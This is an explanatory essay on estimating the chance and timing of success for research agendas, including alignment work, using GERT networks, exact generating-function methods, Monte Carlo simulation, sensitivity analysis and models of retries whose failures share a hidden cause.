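Averaging more experts' forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 programming tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. Beforehand, economists predicted that the tools would cut completion times by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent, but completion times rose by 19 per cent. The tools are now out of date, but the forecasts still show that experts with different training can make nearly the same error. The developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, so a team that wants to know how long its past experiments took should check dated logs instead of asking the people who ran them.

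### How simulated schedules have turned out

Even with reasonable inputs, a simulation may be wrong about the whole project. NASA probably has the longest public record of such simulations. It used PERT in the 1960s but, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), phased it out in 1967 after concluding that the effect on accuracy did not justify the cost. Since 2009, NASA has required its larger projects to have a joint confidence level, the probability of meeting both the budget and the launch date. To estimate it, analysts assign costs and uncertain durations to the tasks in a schedule, add risks that may or may not occur, and run a Monte Carlo simulation. NASA then normally commits to a budget and date with a 70 per cent joint confidence level.

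Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had such an analysis with 25 that didn't. He measured how much longer each mission's development took than the project had estimated at its preliminary design review. The average schedule overrun was 29.1 per cent with the analysis and 27.7 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. Development cost overruns were also almost identical, at 28.0 and 27.5 per cent. Individual missions varied so much that only a large improvement would have been visible. More importantly, NASA makes its commitment at a later review, so the comparison shows whether the policy improved the projects' early estimates but doesn't test the 70 per cent figure.

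Prince also lists what NASA committed to spend on each mission and what it actually spent, which allows a rough test of the cost estimates. If the probability of meeting both the budget and the date is 70 per cent, the probability of meeting the budget alone must be at least 70 per cent. One of his lists includes 11 missions from the group with a joint confidence level. Six of them stayed within the commitment, when about eight should have. Another list, with slightly different figures, includes all 13, and again six stayed within it, when about nine should have. If the probability of meeting the budget were 70 per cent, results this low would occur by chance about one time in five for the first list and one time in sixteen for the second. NASA can also approve commitments at other levels, so the lists are only weak evidence of overconfidence.

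The NASA Office of Inspector General was more positive than Prince. It reviewed 22 projects worth more than $49 billion and thought the policy was helping NASA address its long history of overruns. But when it examined nine projects in depth, it found significant weaknesses in the schedules, risk assessments or cost estimates for five of them. It recommended that NASA require the use of historical data, and warned that the process could not fully deal with unforeseen risks or with NASA's habit of underestimating technical complexity.

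Overruns have continued. Of the 53 major NASA projects that had finished development or reached its final phase since 2009, 23 had cost overruns of 15 per cent or more, according to a 2025 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO also reported that, by 2026, the Orion crew capsule accounted for almost 75 per cent of the cumulative overruns of all major projects then in development. A check of a set of forecasts should therefore measure the size of the misses as well as their number.

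These results are only indirectly relevant to research. NASA calculates the joint confidence level about halfway through development, after reviewers have decided that the preliminary design is mature enough to build. By then the main question is how long the work will take, whereas an alignment team may not know whether its method can work at all. Prince's missions all reached launch, so at best they are evidence of how long projects take when they succeed. But NASA's engineers have decades of past missions to learn from and still take almost 30 per cent longer than they expected at the preliminary design review, so it would be surprising if an alignment team's first estimates were more accurate.

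There is even less evidence about GERT itself. The research networks by Enlow and Pritsker and by Taylor and Moore are worked examples, and neither pair compared a forecast with a completed research project. Pregina and Kannan's check against real construction projects has no obvious equivalent for research. If anyone has scored GERT forecasts of research against the outcomes, advocates of the method don't usually cite the result. A funder therefore has no track record for judging a GERT estimate that an agenda has a 40 per cent chance of success.

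### Estimating without a record

A team without comparable projects can still use a network, but it should enter a range for each uncertain probability and report how much the result changes. In the example agenda, once A has failed, success depends on B working (0.25) and then on the method passing the test at scale (0.6), which gives a chance of 15 per cent. If experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 0.4 for B and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the test, varying only B gives results from 6 to 24 per cent, and varying only the test gives results from 10 to 20 per cent. Varying both gives results from 4 to 32 per cent. The extremes of that last range are unlikely unless the same mistake affects both estimates, which is possible if the same people supplied them.

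A range from 4 to 32 per cent describes what the team knows more fairly than "15 per cent", and it can be enough for a decision. Suppose a funder would support B if it offered at least a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance of passing the test at scale is 0.6, B needs a chance of at least one in six. The experts can then discuss whether B's chance is above or below one in six, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number. If they all think it is above, they need not refine the estimate further. If they disagree, a small trial of B is probably more useful than another round of questions. Taylor and Moore found that GERT results generally depend more on the branch probabilities than on the durations, so it is usually better to spend the effort on the probabilities.

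Ranges are useful only if they are wider for the steps that are harder to predict. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* provides some evidence that this is achievable. The AI models it tested gave fairly well-calibrated ranges for the results of economic trials, with wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict. An alignment team can test its own ranges only by writing them down and checking them as the steps finish. One agenda will produce perhaps five or ten outcomes in several years, too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. A funder that supports thirty agendas could ask all of them for dated estimates in the same format, and would have a couple of hundred outcomes to check in the same period.

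## Calculating the chance and date of success

Once every branch has a probability and a duration, the planner can calculate how likely the project is to succeed and when. For a small network this takes a page of algebra. Large networks, and almost all networks with parallel work, need a simulation. The example agenda is simple enough to solve with algebra, so its exact results can also be used to check a simulation program.

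### The exact method

Suppose a project has to take two branches in a row. The first has a probability of 0.5 and lasts 6 months, and the second has a probability of 0.4 and lasts 10 months. The chance of getting through both is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and doing so takes 6 + 10 = 16 months. Probabilities multiply but durations add, which makes it awkward to keep track of both in a network with many routes. Pritsker solved this by giving each branch a single function:

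w(s) = p·exp(st)

Here p is the probability of the branch, t is its duration, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the durations add up when the planner multiplies the functions. The variable s is included only for this calculation and doesn't stand for anything in the project. Three rules then reduce a network to one function for each end state.

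*The functions of branches in series multiply.* For the two branches above, 0.5·exp(6s) × 0.4·exp(10s) = 0.2·exp(16s), which is the function of a single branch with probability 0.2 and duration 16.

When two branches lead from one node to the same next node and only one of them can happen, their combined function is the sum of their separate functions. For example, if one branch has a probability of 0.3 and takes 4 months, and the other has a probability of 0.2 and takes 9 months, the combined function is 0.3·exp(4s) + 0.2·exp(9s).

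*A loop divides.* Suppose a node has an exit with function w₁ and a loop with function w₂. The project may leave at once (w₁), after one loop (w₁w₂), after two (w₁w₂²), and so on. These are alternatives, so their functions add up to w₁(1 + w₂ + w₂² + …) = w₁/(1 − w₂). A loop with probability b and duration t has w₂ = b·exp(st), so it divides the exit's function by 1 − b·exp(st).

Setting s to 0 turns every exponential into 1, which leaves the probability of reaching the end state. To find the mean time, the planner differentiates the function with respect to s, sets s to 0, and divides by that probability. The derivative of p·exp(st) at s = 0 is p × t, so for the two alternative branches above the derivative is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 3. The probability is 0.5, so the mean time is 3/0.5 = 6 months. Without the division, the answer would be 3 months, which is shorter than either branch.

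Pritsker illustrates loops with a puzzle about a thief in a dungeon who picks one of three doors at random. One leads straight to freedom. The other two lead into tunnels that bring him back to the dungeon after one and three units of time, and he then picks at random from all three doors again. Both loops return to the same node, so their functions add before the division, and the function for freedom is (1/3) / (1 − exp(s)/3 − exp(3s)/3). At s = 0 this equals 1, so the thief is certain to escape eventually. His mean time to freedom is 4 units.

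Networks with several loops in different places need a more general formula, Mason's rule, which Pritsker took from the theory of signal flowgraphs. The denominator is 1 minus the sum of the functions of all the loops, plus the sum of the products for every pair of loops with no node in common, minus the sum of the products for every such set of three, and so on. The numerator is the sum of the functions of the direct paths, each multiplied by the same kind of expression as the denominator, but including only the loops that share no node with that path.

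If the duration of a branch is random, the average of exp(st) over all its possible durations, called the moment generating function, replaces exp(st). The mean completion time then depends only on the mean duration of each branch, but the spread also depends on how much each duration varies. Pritsker solved one small network with a loop for four kinds of distribution with the same means. The mean completion time was 9.33 units in every case, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 2.1 with fixed durations and 6.4 with exponential ones, under which most activities finish fairly early and a few take very long. A planner who wants the chance of meeting a deadline therefore needs the distributions as well as the means.

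### Solving the example agenda

In the example agenda, formulating the problem has the function exp(6s). After each attempt at approach A, the chance of another 12-month attempt is 0.4, so by the loop rule the function for A eventually working is 0.3·exp(12s) / [1 − 0.4·exp(12s)]. The function for A eventually proving dead is the same, because the two outcomes are equally likely on every attempt. Approach B, which the team tries only after a dead end, works with the function 0.25·exp(18s), and passing the test at scale has the function 0.6·exp(6s). Putting these together gives the function for success:

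w(s) = exp(6s) × 0.3·exp(12s) / [1 − 0.4·exp(12s)] × [1 + 0.25·exp(18s)] × 0.6·exp(6s)

In the third factor, the 1 represents going straight from A to the test, and the other term represents the detour through B. Collecting terms gives:

w(s) = 0.18·exp(24s) × [1 + 0.25·exp(18s)] / [1 − 0.4·exp(12s)]

At s = 0 this is 0.18 × 1.25 / 0.6, so the agenda has a 0.375 chance of success. The derivative at s = 0 is 13.35, and dividing it by 0.375 gives a mean time of 35.6 months for successful runs. The shortest route accounts for 24 of these months. Repeated attempts at A add 8 months on average, and B adds 3.6, because one in five successful runs goes through B, which takes 18 months longer.

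Since the durations are fixed, the planner can also expand the function into separate terms:

w(s) = 0.18·exp(24s) + 0.072·exp(36s) + 0.045·exp(42s) + 0.0288·exp(48s) + …

Each coefficient is the chance of succeeding in exactly that month. Adding them up gives the chance of success by any date.

| Date | Chance of success by then | Share of all eventual successes |
|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 0.180 | 48% |
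| Month 36 | 0.252 | 67% |
| Month 48 | 0.326 | 87% |
| Month 60 | 0.355 | 95% |
| No limit | 0.375 | 100% |

The milestone chain for this agenda gave a finishing date of month 24. That is the most likely month for success, but the chance of meeting that date is only 18 per cent.

The same rules give the functions for failure. The agenda ends in abandonment with probability 0.625, after 40.6 months on average. Failures take longer than successes because most of them come at the end of approach B, after the team has exhausted A. In Taylor and Moore's research project, by contrast, failed runs took less than half as long as successful ones. The agenda averages 38.75 months of work across all runs, so a funder who supported many agendas like it would pay for about 103 months of work per success (38.75/0.375).

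When a function is too complicated to expand, Pritsker suggests several ways of approximating the distribution. The simplest is to assume a normal curve with the correct mean and variance. He warns that this doesn't suit every problem, and it doesn't suit the example agenda. The standard deviation of the agenda's time given success is 14.6 months, so a normal curve centred on the mean of 35.6 months would place about 21 per cent of the successes before month 24, although the agenda cannot succeed that early.

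### Adding costs

Pritsker's temperature-control example extends the method to costs. Each branch has the function p·exp(s₁t + s₂c), where c is its cost. Differentiating with respect to s₁ gives the mean time, and with respect to s₂ the mean cost.

The company in the example can control its system electrically or pneumatically. The electrical route leads to a product if electrical control is feasible (0.7), at least one of alternating and direct current is suitable (0.84), and the unit comes within the market price (0.7). Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.4116. The steps take 8, 2, 5 and 1 weeks, or 16 in all. The 2-week step costs $11,500 if only one kind of current is suitable and $20,000 if both are, and the other steps cost $61,500 together, so the mean cost of a success is $76,643.

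Pritsker's 16 weeks measure total effort rather than elapsed time, so the investigations of the two kinds of current both add to the total even though they happen at the same time. The probability of 0.4116 leaves out the pneumatic route, so the company's overall chance of getting a product is higher.

### Why "and" nodes defeat the exact method

The three rules are not enough when a node has to wait for more than one branch. As in PERT, using the longest average duration among the parallel activities underestimates the wait. In one of Pritsker's examples, one activity always takes 8 units of time, and the other takes 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The longer of the two averages is 8 units, but the wait for both averages 9.4.

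The time at an "and" node is the later of two finishing times, and its w-function is neither the sum nor the product of the two branches' w-functions. If all the durations are fixed and there are no loops, the planner can list every combination, as in this example. But four parallel activities with three possible durations each have 81 combinations, and a loop makes the list infinite. With random durations, the chance that two independent activities have both finished by a given date is the product of their separate chances. This product is easy to calculate for one pair, but converting it back to a w-function requires a difficult integral.

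The activities are often not independent, either. Two routes that share an early step will both be late if that step is late, and Barbosa and colleagues point out that in general this prevents any simplification of the formula for the completion time. *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures* (Krivulin, 1993) gives an example with six activities. The formula for its completion time fits on one line and uses only additions and maxima, but Krivulin considers the expected value very difficult or even impossible to derive for general random durations. Inclusive-or nodes cause the same difficulty, except that the formula takes the earlier of two times instead of the later.

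### The simulation algorithm

Simulation avoids the problem because the computer can draw both durations and take the longer one. For a network like the example agenda, where only one activity runs at a time, the program needs seven steps.

1. Set the clock to zero and place the project at the start node.
2. Choose one of the branches leaving the current node, using a random number and the branch probabilities.
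3. Draw a duration for that branch and add it to the clock. If the planner is tracking costs, add the cost of the branch to a running total.
4. Move to the node where the branch ends. If it is an end state, record which one it is, along with the time, and end the run.
5. If the clock has passed a limit well beyond any date of interest, record the run as unfinished and end it. Otherwise, return to step 2.
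6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are enough runs.
7. To find the chance of success by a date, count the runs that succeeded by then and divide by the number of all runs. To find the mean time given success, average the times of the successful runs only.

In one run of the example agenda, the first attempt at A might fail at month 18 in a way the team can repair. The second attempt works at month 30, but the method fails the test at scale, and the run ends in abandonment at month 36.

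To handle parallel work, Barbosa and colleagues divide the network into blocks, which may contain smaller blocks. For a block of parallel work, their program simulates every part and finds the longest path. For a choice, it uses a random number to select one alternative and simulates only that one. For a loop, it draws the number of repetitions and simulates the contents that many times. They limit the number of passes through every loop to guarantee that each run ends. Their networks finish at a single node, so a planner adapting the program to research would also have to make it record whether each run ended in success or abandonment.

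Tracking cost separately in step 3 is useful because two runs of the same length can differ in cost. In a small example from Enlow and Pritsker, two successful runs each take four units of time, but one costs $120 and the other $60 because they pass through different activities.

The chance of success by a given date is the share of all runs, including unfinished ones, that have succeeded by then. Suppose a planner stops every run of the example agenda at month 36, when 25.2 per cent have succeeded, 39.3 per cent have been abandoned, and 35.5 per cent are still going. The chance of success by month 36 is 0.252. Discarding the unfinished runs would give 0.252/0.645, or 0.39, which is higher than the agenda's chance of ever succeeding. Counting them as permanent failures would not change the result for month 36, but it would make the estimate of the eventual chance of success too low.

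The planner also has to decide how many runs are enough. If the true chance of success is p and there are N runs, the standard error of the simulated chance is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.375 and 1,000 runs, it is about 1.5 percentage points, so about 19 in 20 simulations would give a result between 0.34 and 0.41. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The mean time given success depends only on the roughly 375 successful runs, and its standard error is about 0.75 months. If the chance of success were 1 per cent, 1,000 runs would contain about ten successes, too few to show how their dates are distributed.

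These figures make the example agenda a useful test for a new program. If 1,000 runs give a success rate of 0.45, almost five standard errors too high, there is probably a mistake in the code or in how the planner entered the network. Extra runs reduce only the sampling error. A million runs would reduce it to about 0.05 percentage points, but the result would still be wrong if the real chance of A working were 0.1 instead of 0.3.

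### Reading the results

In Taylor and Moore's simulation of a research project, 74.5 per cent of the 1,000 runs succeeded, and 20 per cent of the successful runs took more than 500 days. The chance of success by day 500 is therefore 0.745 × 0.80, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of reaching that day without a solution. Taylor and Moore write that if the firm had to finish by then, a 20 per cent chance of being late might be too risky. The firm's actual risk is twice that, because the 20 per cent doesn't count the runs that fail.

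The mean of 419 days given success has the same limitation. It is a reasonable estimate of how long the project will take if it works, but a manager who writes "expected completion: day 419" in a plan is assuming that it will work. Any simulation report should therefore give the chance of success by several dates, calculated over all the runs, before it gives a mean.

Taylor and Moore also describe 1,514 days, the longest of their 1,000 runs, as the maximum time the project will take. Their network has loops that can repeat any number of times, so there is no maximum, and a simulation with 100,000 runs would almost certainly include a longer run.

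Simple arithmetic can catch errors in the results. Taylor and Moore report a 0.96 probability that a failed project will cost at least $350,000, but failures in their simulation cost about $195,000 on average. If 96 per cent of failures cost $350,000 or more, the average would have to be at least $336,000. Presumably 0.96 is the probability that a failure costs *less* than $350,000.

Enlow and Pritsker used simulation to compare two ways for three researchers to agree on the definition of a problem, running each 400 times. In the first, the researchers pass ideas back and forth through two phases before they vote. In the second, they work in parallel through three phases, with less interaction.

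| | Passing ideas back and forth | Working in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.535 | 0.4925 |
| Mean time given success | 588 | 1,470 |
| Standard deviation of that time | 317 | 1,411 |
| Shortest success | 128 | 16 |
| Longest success | 1,492 | 10,098 |

The chances of success differ by 4.25 percentage points, but with 400 runs each, the standard error of this difference is about 3.5 points, so the two structures may be equally likely to succeed. The difference in mean time is more than eight times its standard error, so it is clearly real for these two networks. It may not hold for real research teams, because the probabilities were invented.

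Enlow and Pritsker repeat the confusion about success in their rule for choosing between plans. The manager sets a maximum cost and a minimum probability, and rejects any plan that doesn't meet both. But the probability in their rule is the chance of finishing by a deadline *given that the plan succeeds*. A plan that fails 95 per cent of the time could meet the minimum if its rare successes were quick. With a deadline of month 36 and a minimum of 0.6, the example agenda would meet it, because its chance of finishing by then given success is 0.67, although its actual chance of success by month 36 is 0.25.

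Their method for updating a forecast is better. At each review, the manager sets the probability of each branch the project has taken to 1, revises any other probabilities based on experience, and runs the network again. In the example agenda, the first attempt at A ends at month 18. If A has worked, the chance of success rises from 0.375 to 0.6. If A is dead, it falls to 0.15. If A needs repair, the chance stays at 0.375 because every attempt has the same odds, but the mean time given success rises from 35.6 to 47.6 months.

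### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how much the results change. Pritsker distinguishes sensitivity, the change in the result per unit of change in the input, from elasticity, which compares the two changes as percentages. Elasticity allows the effect of changing a probability to be compared with the effect of changing a duration. In the example agenda, increasing the chance of passing the test at scale by 10 per cent increases the eventual chance of success by 10 per cent, which is an elasticity of 1. The elasticity for the chance that B works is only 0.2, because only a fifth of the successes go through B.

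Taylor and Moore's rule is that branch probabilities usually matter more than durations. In their example, moving staff away from defining the problem makes the team more likely to have to define it again, which lengthens the whole project. Enlow and Pritsker's experiment doesn't show which matters more, because they raised the probability that one researcher would put forward a proposal from 0.5 to 0.8 and shortened the activity at the same time.

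The table shows the example agenda's chance of success after raising or lowering some inputs by 20 per cent. When the chance that A works goes up or down, the chance that it is dead changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

| Input | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 60 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agenda | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.355 | 0.375 |
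| All durations 20% longer | 0 | 0.180 | 0.326 | 0.375 |
| All durations 20% shorter | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.367 | 0.375 |
| Test at scale passes: 0.48 | 0.144 | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.300 |
| Test at scale passes: 0.72 | 0.216 | 0.302 | 0.426 | 0.450 |
| A works: 0.24 per attempt | 0.144 | 0.202 | 0.309 | 0.330 |
| A works: 0.36 per attempt | 0.216 | 0.302 | 0.401 | 0.420 |
| B works: 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
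| B works: 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.368 | 0.390 |

Taylor and Moore are right when the deadline is month 60. Making every activity 20 per cent longer lowers the chance of success by 3 percentage points, while a similar reduction in the chance of passing the test lowers it by 7. Without a deadline, the durations don't affect the chance of success.

The order changes when the deadline is early. Longer durations reduce the chance of success by month 36 more than any of the changes in probability, and they reduce the chance of success by month 24 to zero. Durations also matter more when the errors are large. If every activity took twice as long as planned, which is plausible in research, the chance of success by month 60 would fall to 0.180, about the same as if the chance of passing the test were halved (0.178). Taylor and Moore's rule is therefore safe only when the deadline is distant and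 the errors are fairly small. A planner with a near deadline should put as much effort into estimating the durations as the probabilities.

Some probabilities also deserve less attention than others. Raising the chance that B works from 0.25 to 0.30 adds only 1.5 percentage points to the eventual chance of success and does not change the chance of success by month 36.

Sampling error in a simulation can hide small effects. With two separate simulations of 1,000 runs each, the difference between their results would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is more than the whole effect of the change in B. Using the same random numbers in both simulations reduces this error, because the results then differ only in runs where the change affects the outcome. Krivulin gives conditions under which simulated runs also provide unbiased estimates of how a small change affects durations.

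### When the deadline is uncertain

A funder rarely knows the date by which AI developers will need a safety method. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that the deadline is month 24, a 0.5 chance that it is month 60, and a 0.25 chance that there is no deadline. The chance that the example agenda succeeds in time is the average of its chances for the three cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.25 × 0.180 + 0.5 × 0.355 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.316

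Using month 60 as a compromise deadline would give a 0.355 chance of success. This is too high, because moving the deadline from month 60 to month 24 lowers the chance by 17.5 percentage points, whereas removing the deadline raises it by only 2. A simulation can draw a deadline at the start of each run and count a success only if it comes in time.

Even the 0.316 is somewhat optimistic, because the fixed durations place the earliest successes exactly on the first deadline. If each duration were equally likely to be slightly shorter or slightly longer, about half of those successes would arrive after month 24, and some of those at month 60 would also be late. The chance of succeeding in time would drop to about 0.29. When many runs finish exactly on a deadline, the planner should replace the fixed durations with ranges.

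The weighted average also assumes that the deadline is independent of research progress, which is doubtful for alignment. Rapid progress in AI might bring the deadline forward and also give researchers better tools. Halving all durations in the case with the month-24 deadline would raise the agenda's chance in that case from 0.180 to 0.326, and its overall chance would be 0.353. But an early deadline might instead force the team to test its method on more capable models that are harder to examine. If this halved the chance of passing the test at scale in that case, the overall chance would be 0.294. To include such a connection, the program has to draw the deadline first and then use the probabilities and durations for that deadline.

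## Modelling retries when researchers learn and failures share a cause

In the example agenda, a repairable failure of approach A loops back to another attempt, which has the same 0.3 chance of working as the first. The chance would still be 0.3 after five failures, but by then most researchers would have revised their estimate. They might raise it because they had learned enough to make the next attempt better, or lower it because they had begun to suspect that A can't work at all.

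### When a loop is justified

A loop models retries accurately only if it returns to what Enlow and Pritsker called a point of regeneration, where past attempts no longer affect the odds. Throwing a die until it shows a six meets this condition. Enlow and Pritsker doubted that real research ever does, because researchers remember their failures.

Their alternative is to draw repeated attempts in series. If the first attempt fails, the project moves to a second attempt with its own branches, and then to a third, each with new probabilities and durations. When a group repeatedly tries to define a problem, Enlow and Pritsker expected later attempts to be shorter and more likely to succeed. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that each attempt works given that all the earlier ones failed, the chance that one of the three works is:

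p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃

A planner who draws attempts in series also has to decide how many the team will make. In one of Enlow and Pritsker's networks, the group re-examines the original need after failing five times to define the problem. Enlow and Pritsker thought being able to set such a limit was a major strength of the method, because real projects run out of time or money, and they mentioned Dyna-Soar and Skybolt, two cancelled American military programmes.

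They did allow a loop if a failure changes the whole problem. In their example, a group trying to start a car in the Alaskan winter discovers that the real need is to get workers from their housing to a factory. The group turns from warm motor oil to public transport, so its earlier failures hardly matter. Even then, there is no reason to expect the new problem to have the same odds of success as the old one.

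Enlow and Pritsker justified their loop for testing configurations of the silicon-refining apparatus by saying that consecutive attempts are "distinctly different". But attempts can differ without being independent. If all the configurations use a container that contaminates the silicon, they will all fail, however much they differ in other ways.

### Three attempts at one approach

Suppose a team will try an approach up to three times, and the first attempt has a 0.3 chance of working. For simplicity, each attempt either works or fails, and a failure never prevents the team from trying again.

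If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the team has a 0.657 chance of success.

If the team learns from its failures, the chances of success on the three attempts might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The probability that all three fail is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 0.79.

Now suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the approach is workable, in which case each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success, and a 0.5 chance that it is hopeless and every attempt will fail. The first attempt still has a 0.3 chance of working (0.5 × 0.6). But the chance that at least one of three attempts works is only 0.468, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), and no number of attempts could raise it above 0.5.

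It may help to imagine 100 teams in this position, 50 with a workable approach and 50 with a hopeless one. On the first attempt, 30 of the 50 workable approaches succeed. That leaves 70 teams, only 20 of which have an approach that can work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

- Chance that the approach is workable and the first attempt fails: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
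- Chance that the approach is hopeless and the first attempt fails: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Total chance that the first attempt fails: 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7
- Chance that the approach is workable, given this failure: 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286
- Chance that the second attempt works: 0.286 × 0.6 = 0.171

A second failure lowers the chance that the approach is workable to 0.138, and the third attempt has a 0.083 chance of working.

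| | First attempt | Second, if needed | Third, if needed | Success within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.657 |
| Learning | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.790 |
| Possibly hopeless approach | 0.3 | 0.171 | 0.083 | 0.468 |

A planner can't tell from records of first attempts which row applies, because all three rows start at 0.3. The planner needs records of second and third attempts, or has to ask experts how likely a second attempt is to work if the first fails. Their answers can account for both learning and doubts about the approach. If learning raised a workable approach's chance of success from 0.6 on the first attempt to 0.7 on the second and 0.8 on the third, a second attempt would have a 0.2 chance of working after a first failure, and the chance of success within three attempts would be 0.488. Learning doesn't help much here, because most of the risk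 is that the approach is hopeless.

The mean time given success is especially misleading here. If every attempt takes 12 months, successes take 21.2 months on average with independent attempts, 22.6 with learning and only 17.5 with the possibly hopeless approach. The approach least likely to succeed looks the fastest because, when it works, it usually works early.

### Uncertainty about a probability

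This matters even when an approach isn't simply workable or hopeless. The three experts in the earlier example gave approach A chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of working, which average 0.3. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance that three attempts all fail is the average of 0.5³, 0.7³ and 0.9³, which is 0.399. The chance that at least one works is therefore 0.601, compared with 0.657 if the planner uses 0.3 for every attempt. If the first attempt fails, the second has only a 0.262 chance of working, because the failure makes the most pessimistic expert more likely to be right.

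Whenever the chance of success is the same on every attempt but not known exactly, several attempts are less likely to produce at least one success than the average chance suggests. How much less likely depends on how much evidence supports the average.

The strength of the evidence behind an estimate can be expressed as a number of past attempts. If 0.3 comes from three successes in ten comparable attempts, one more failure lowers it to 3/11, or 0.27. If 0.3 is a guess worth about two attempts, it counts as 0.6 successes in two, and one more failure lowers it to 0.6/3, or 0.2. Both results follow from the beta distribution, a common way to describe an uncertain probability. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 0.618 with the better evidence and 0.524 with the guess.

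### Simulating hidden facts

A Monte Carlo simulation can handle all this with a small change to the algorithm.

1. At the start of each run, draw the facts that the team doesn't know, such as whether A is workable, and keep them fixed for the whole run.
2. Draw the result of each attempt using the probabilities that go with those facts.
3. Let the simulated team's decisions depend only on results it has already seen. It may give up after two failures, for example, but not because A is hopeless.
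4. Record the hidden facts along with the result.

If the program redraws the hidden facts before each attempt, every attempt has a 0.3 chance, so the result returns to 0.657. The same happens if a planner replaces 0.3 with a range from 0.1 to 0.5 and the program draws a new value on each loop. The fourth step helps catch this mistake. Among the runs in which the first attempt at a possibly hopeless approach fails, about 28.6 per cent should have a workable approach.

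For the example agenda, the planner also needs to know how often each kind of failure occurs with a workable approach and with a hopeless one. The numbers below leave the original probabilities for the first attempt unchanged.

| | Works | Fails repairably | Appears dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is workable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A is hopeless | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The team will sometimes give up on a workable approach, so "proves A dead" has become "appears dead". A repairable failure now lowers the chance that A is workable from 0.5 to 0.25, because hopeless approaches produce such failures three times as often as workable ones. It also lowers the agenda's chance of success from 0.319 to 0.234, whereas in the original network it left that chance unchanged.

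If repairable failures were equally common in both cases, say with probability 0.4, they would provide no evidence about whether A was workable. The workable row would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the hopeless row would be 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The original loop would then give exactly the right results, even though A might be hopeless. So before drawing a loop, the planner should ask whether this kind of failure would be more common if the approach could never work. Crashed training runs probably wouldn't be more common, but having to adjust a detector again after every trial might well be.

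### Approaches that share an assumption

Approaches A and B might both depend on the assumption that a hidden aim has some influence on the model during the team's tests, even though one examines the model's internal activity and the other its behaviour. If the aim stays dormant in every situation the team can stage, neither approach will find it.

Suppose this assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true. If it is true, A has the probabilities in the "workable" row above, and B has a 0.5 chance of working. If it is false, A has the probabilities in the "hopeless" row, and B can't work. Before A is tried, B still has a 0.25 chance of working, as in the original agenda. But the team tries B only after A appears dead, and by then the assumption has only a 0.2 chance of being true, so B's chance is 0.1.

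| Version of the agenda | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 60 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 0.180 | 0.252 | 0.355 | 0.375 |
| A may be hopeless, B unaffected | 0.180 | 0.216 | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| A and B share an assumption | 0.180 | 0.216 | 0.261 | 0.263 |

The chance of success by the earliest date is the same in every version, because hidden facts make a difference only after something has failed. But the shared assumption raises the work needed per success from about 103 months to about 161.

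An expert who says that B has a 0.25 chance may be thinking of B on its own, but the network uses the chance that B works after A has failed. So the team should ask, "Suppose we have given up on A. What is the chance that B works?" It should also ask what would have to be true for both approaches to work, and give that assumption its own probability.

A shared assumption has the opposite effect on steps that must all succeed. Two required steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, both succeed with probability 0.09 if they are independent. If both depend on an assumption that has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each has a 0.6 chance when it is true and no chance otherwise, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. So treating related steps as independent overestimates the chance that at least one of a set of alternatives succeeds, and underestimates the chance that a long chain of required steps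 succeeds, unless the experts' estimates for later steps already assume that the earlier ones succeeded.

Failures can also spread directly from one task to another. Ellinas and Masuda (2018), in *Modelling project failure and its mitigation in a time-stamped network*, simulated this using a 723-task plan for a defence product. In their model, a failed task can cause the tasks that depend on it to fail, but a gap between them makes this less likely, so postponing later tasks can contain the damage. A gap would not help if both tasks relied on the same false assumption.

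Testing the assumption early would help much more. In the runs where it is false, the team spends 48 months on average trying approaches that can't work. If a quick, perfectly reliable test revealed this as soon as the team had formulated the problem, the work needed per success would fall from 161 months to 70. Real tests are slower and make mistakes, but even a mediocre one could be worth several weeks of work.

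### Evidence on repeated attempts

In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (2019), Yin, Wang and colleagues tested whether chance or learning better explains how people succeed after failing. They used data on 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 58,111 startups with venture capital, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. They counted a grant application as a success if it was funded, a startup if it went public or was sold at a high price, and an attack if it killed at least one person.

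The attempt just before a success was better on average than the first, for example in reviewers' scores for grant applications. Luck alone wouldn't explain that improvement. But if everyone learned steadily, long runs of failures should be rarer than if the odds of success stayed constant, and in all three datasets they were more common.

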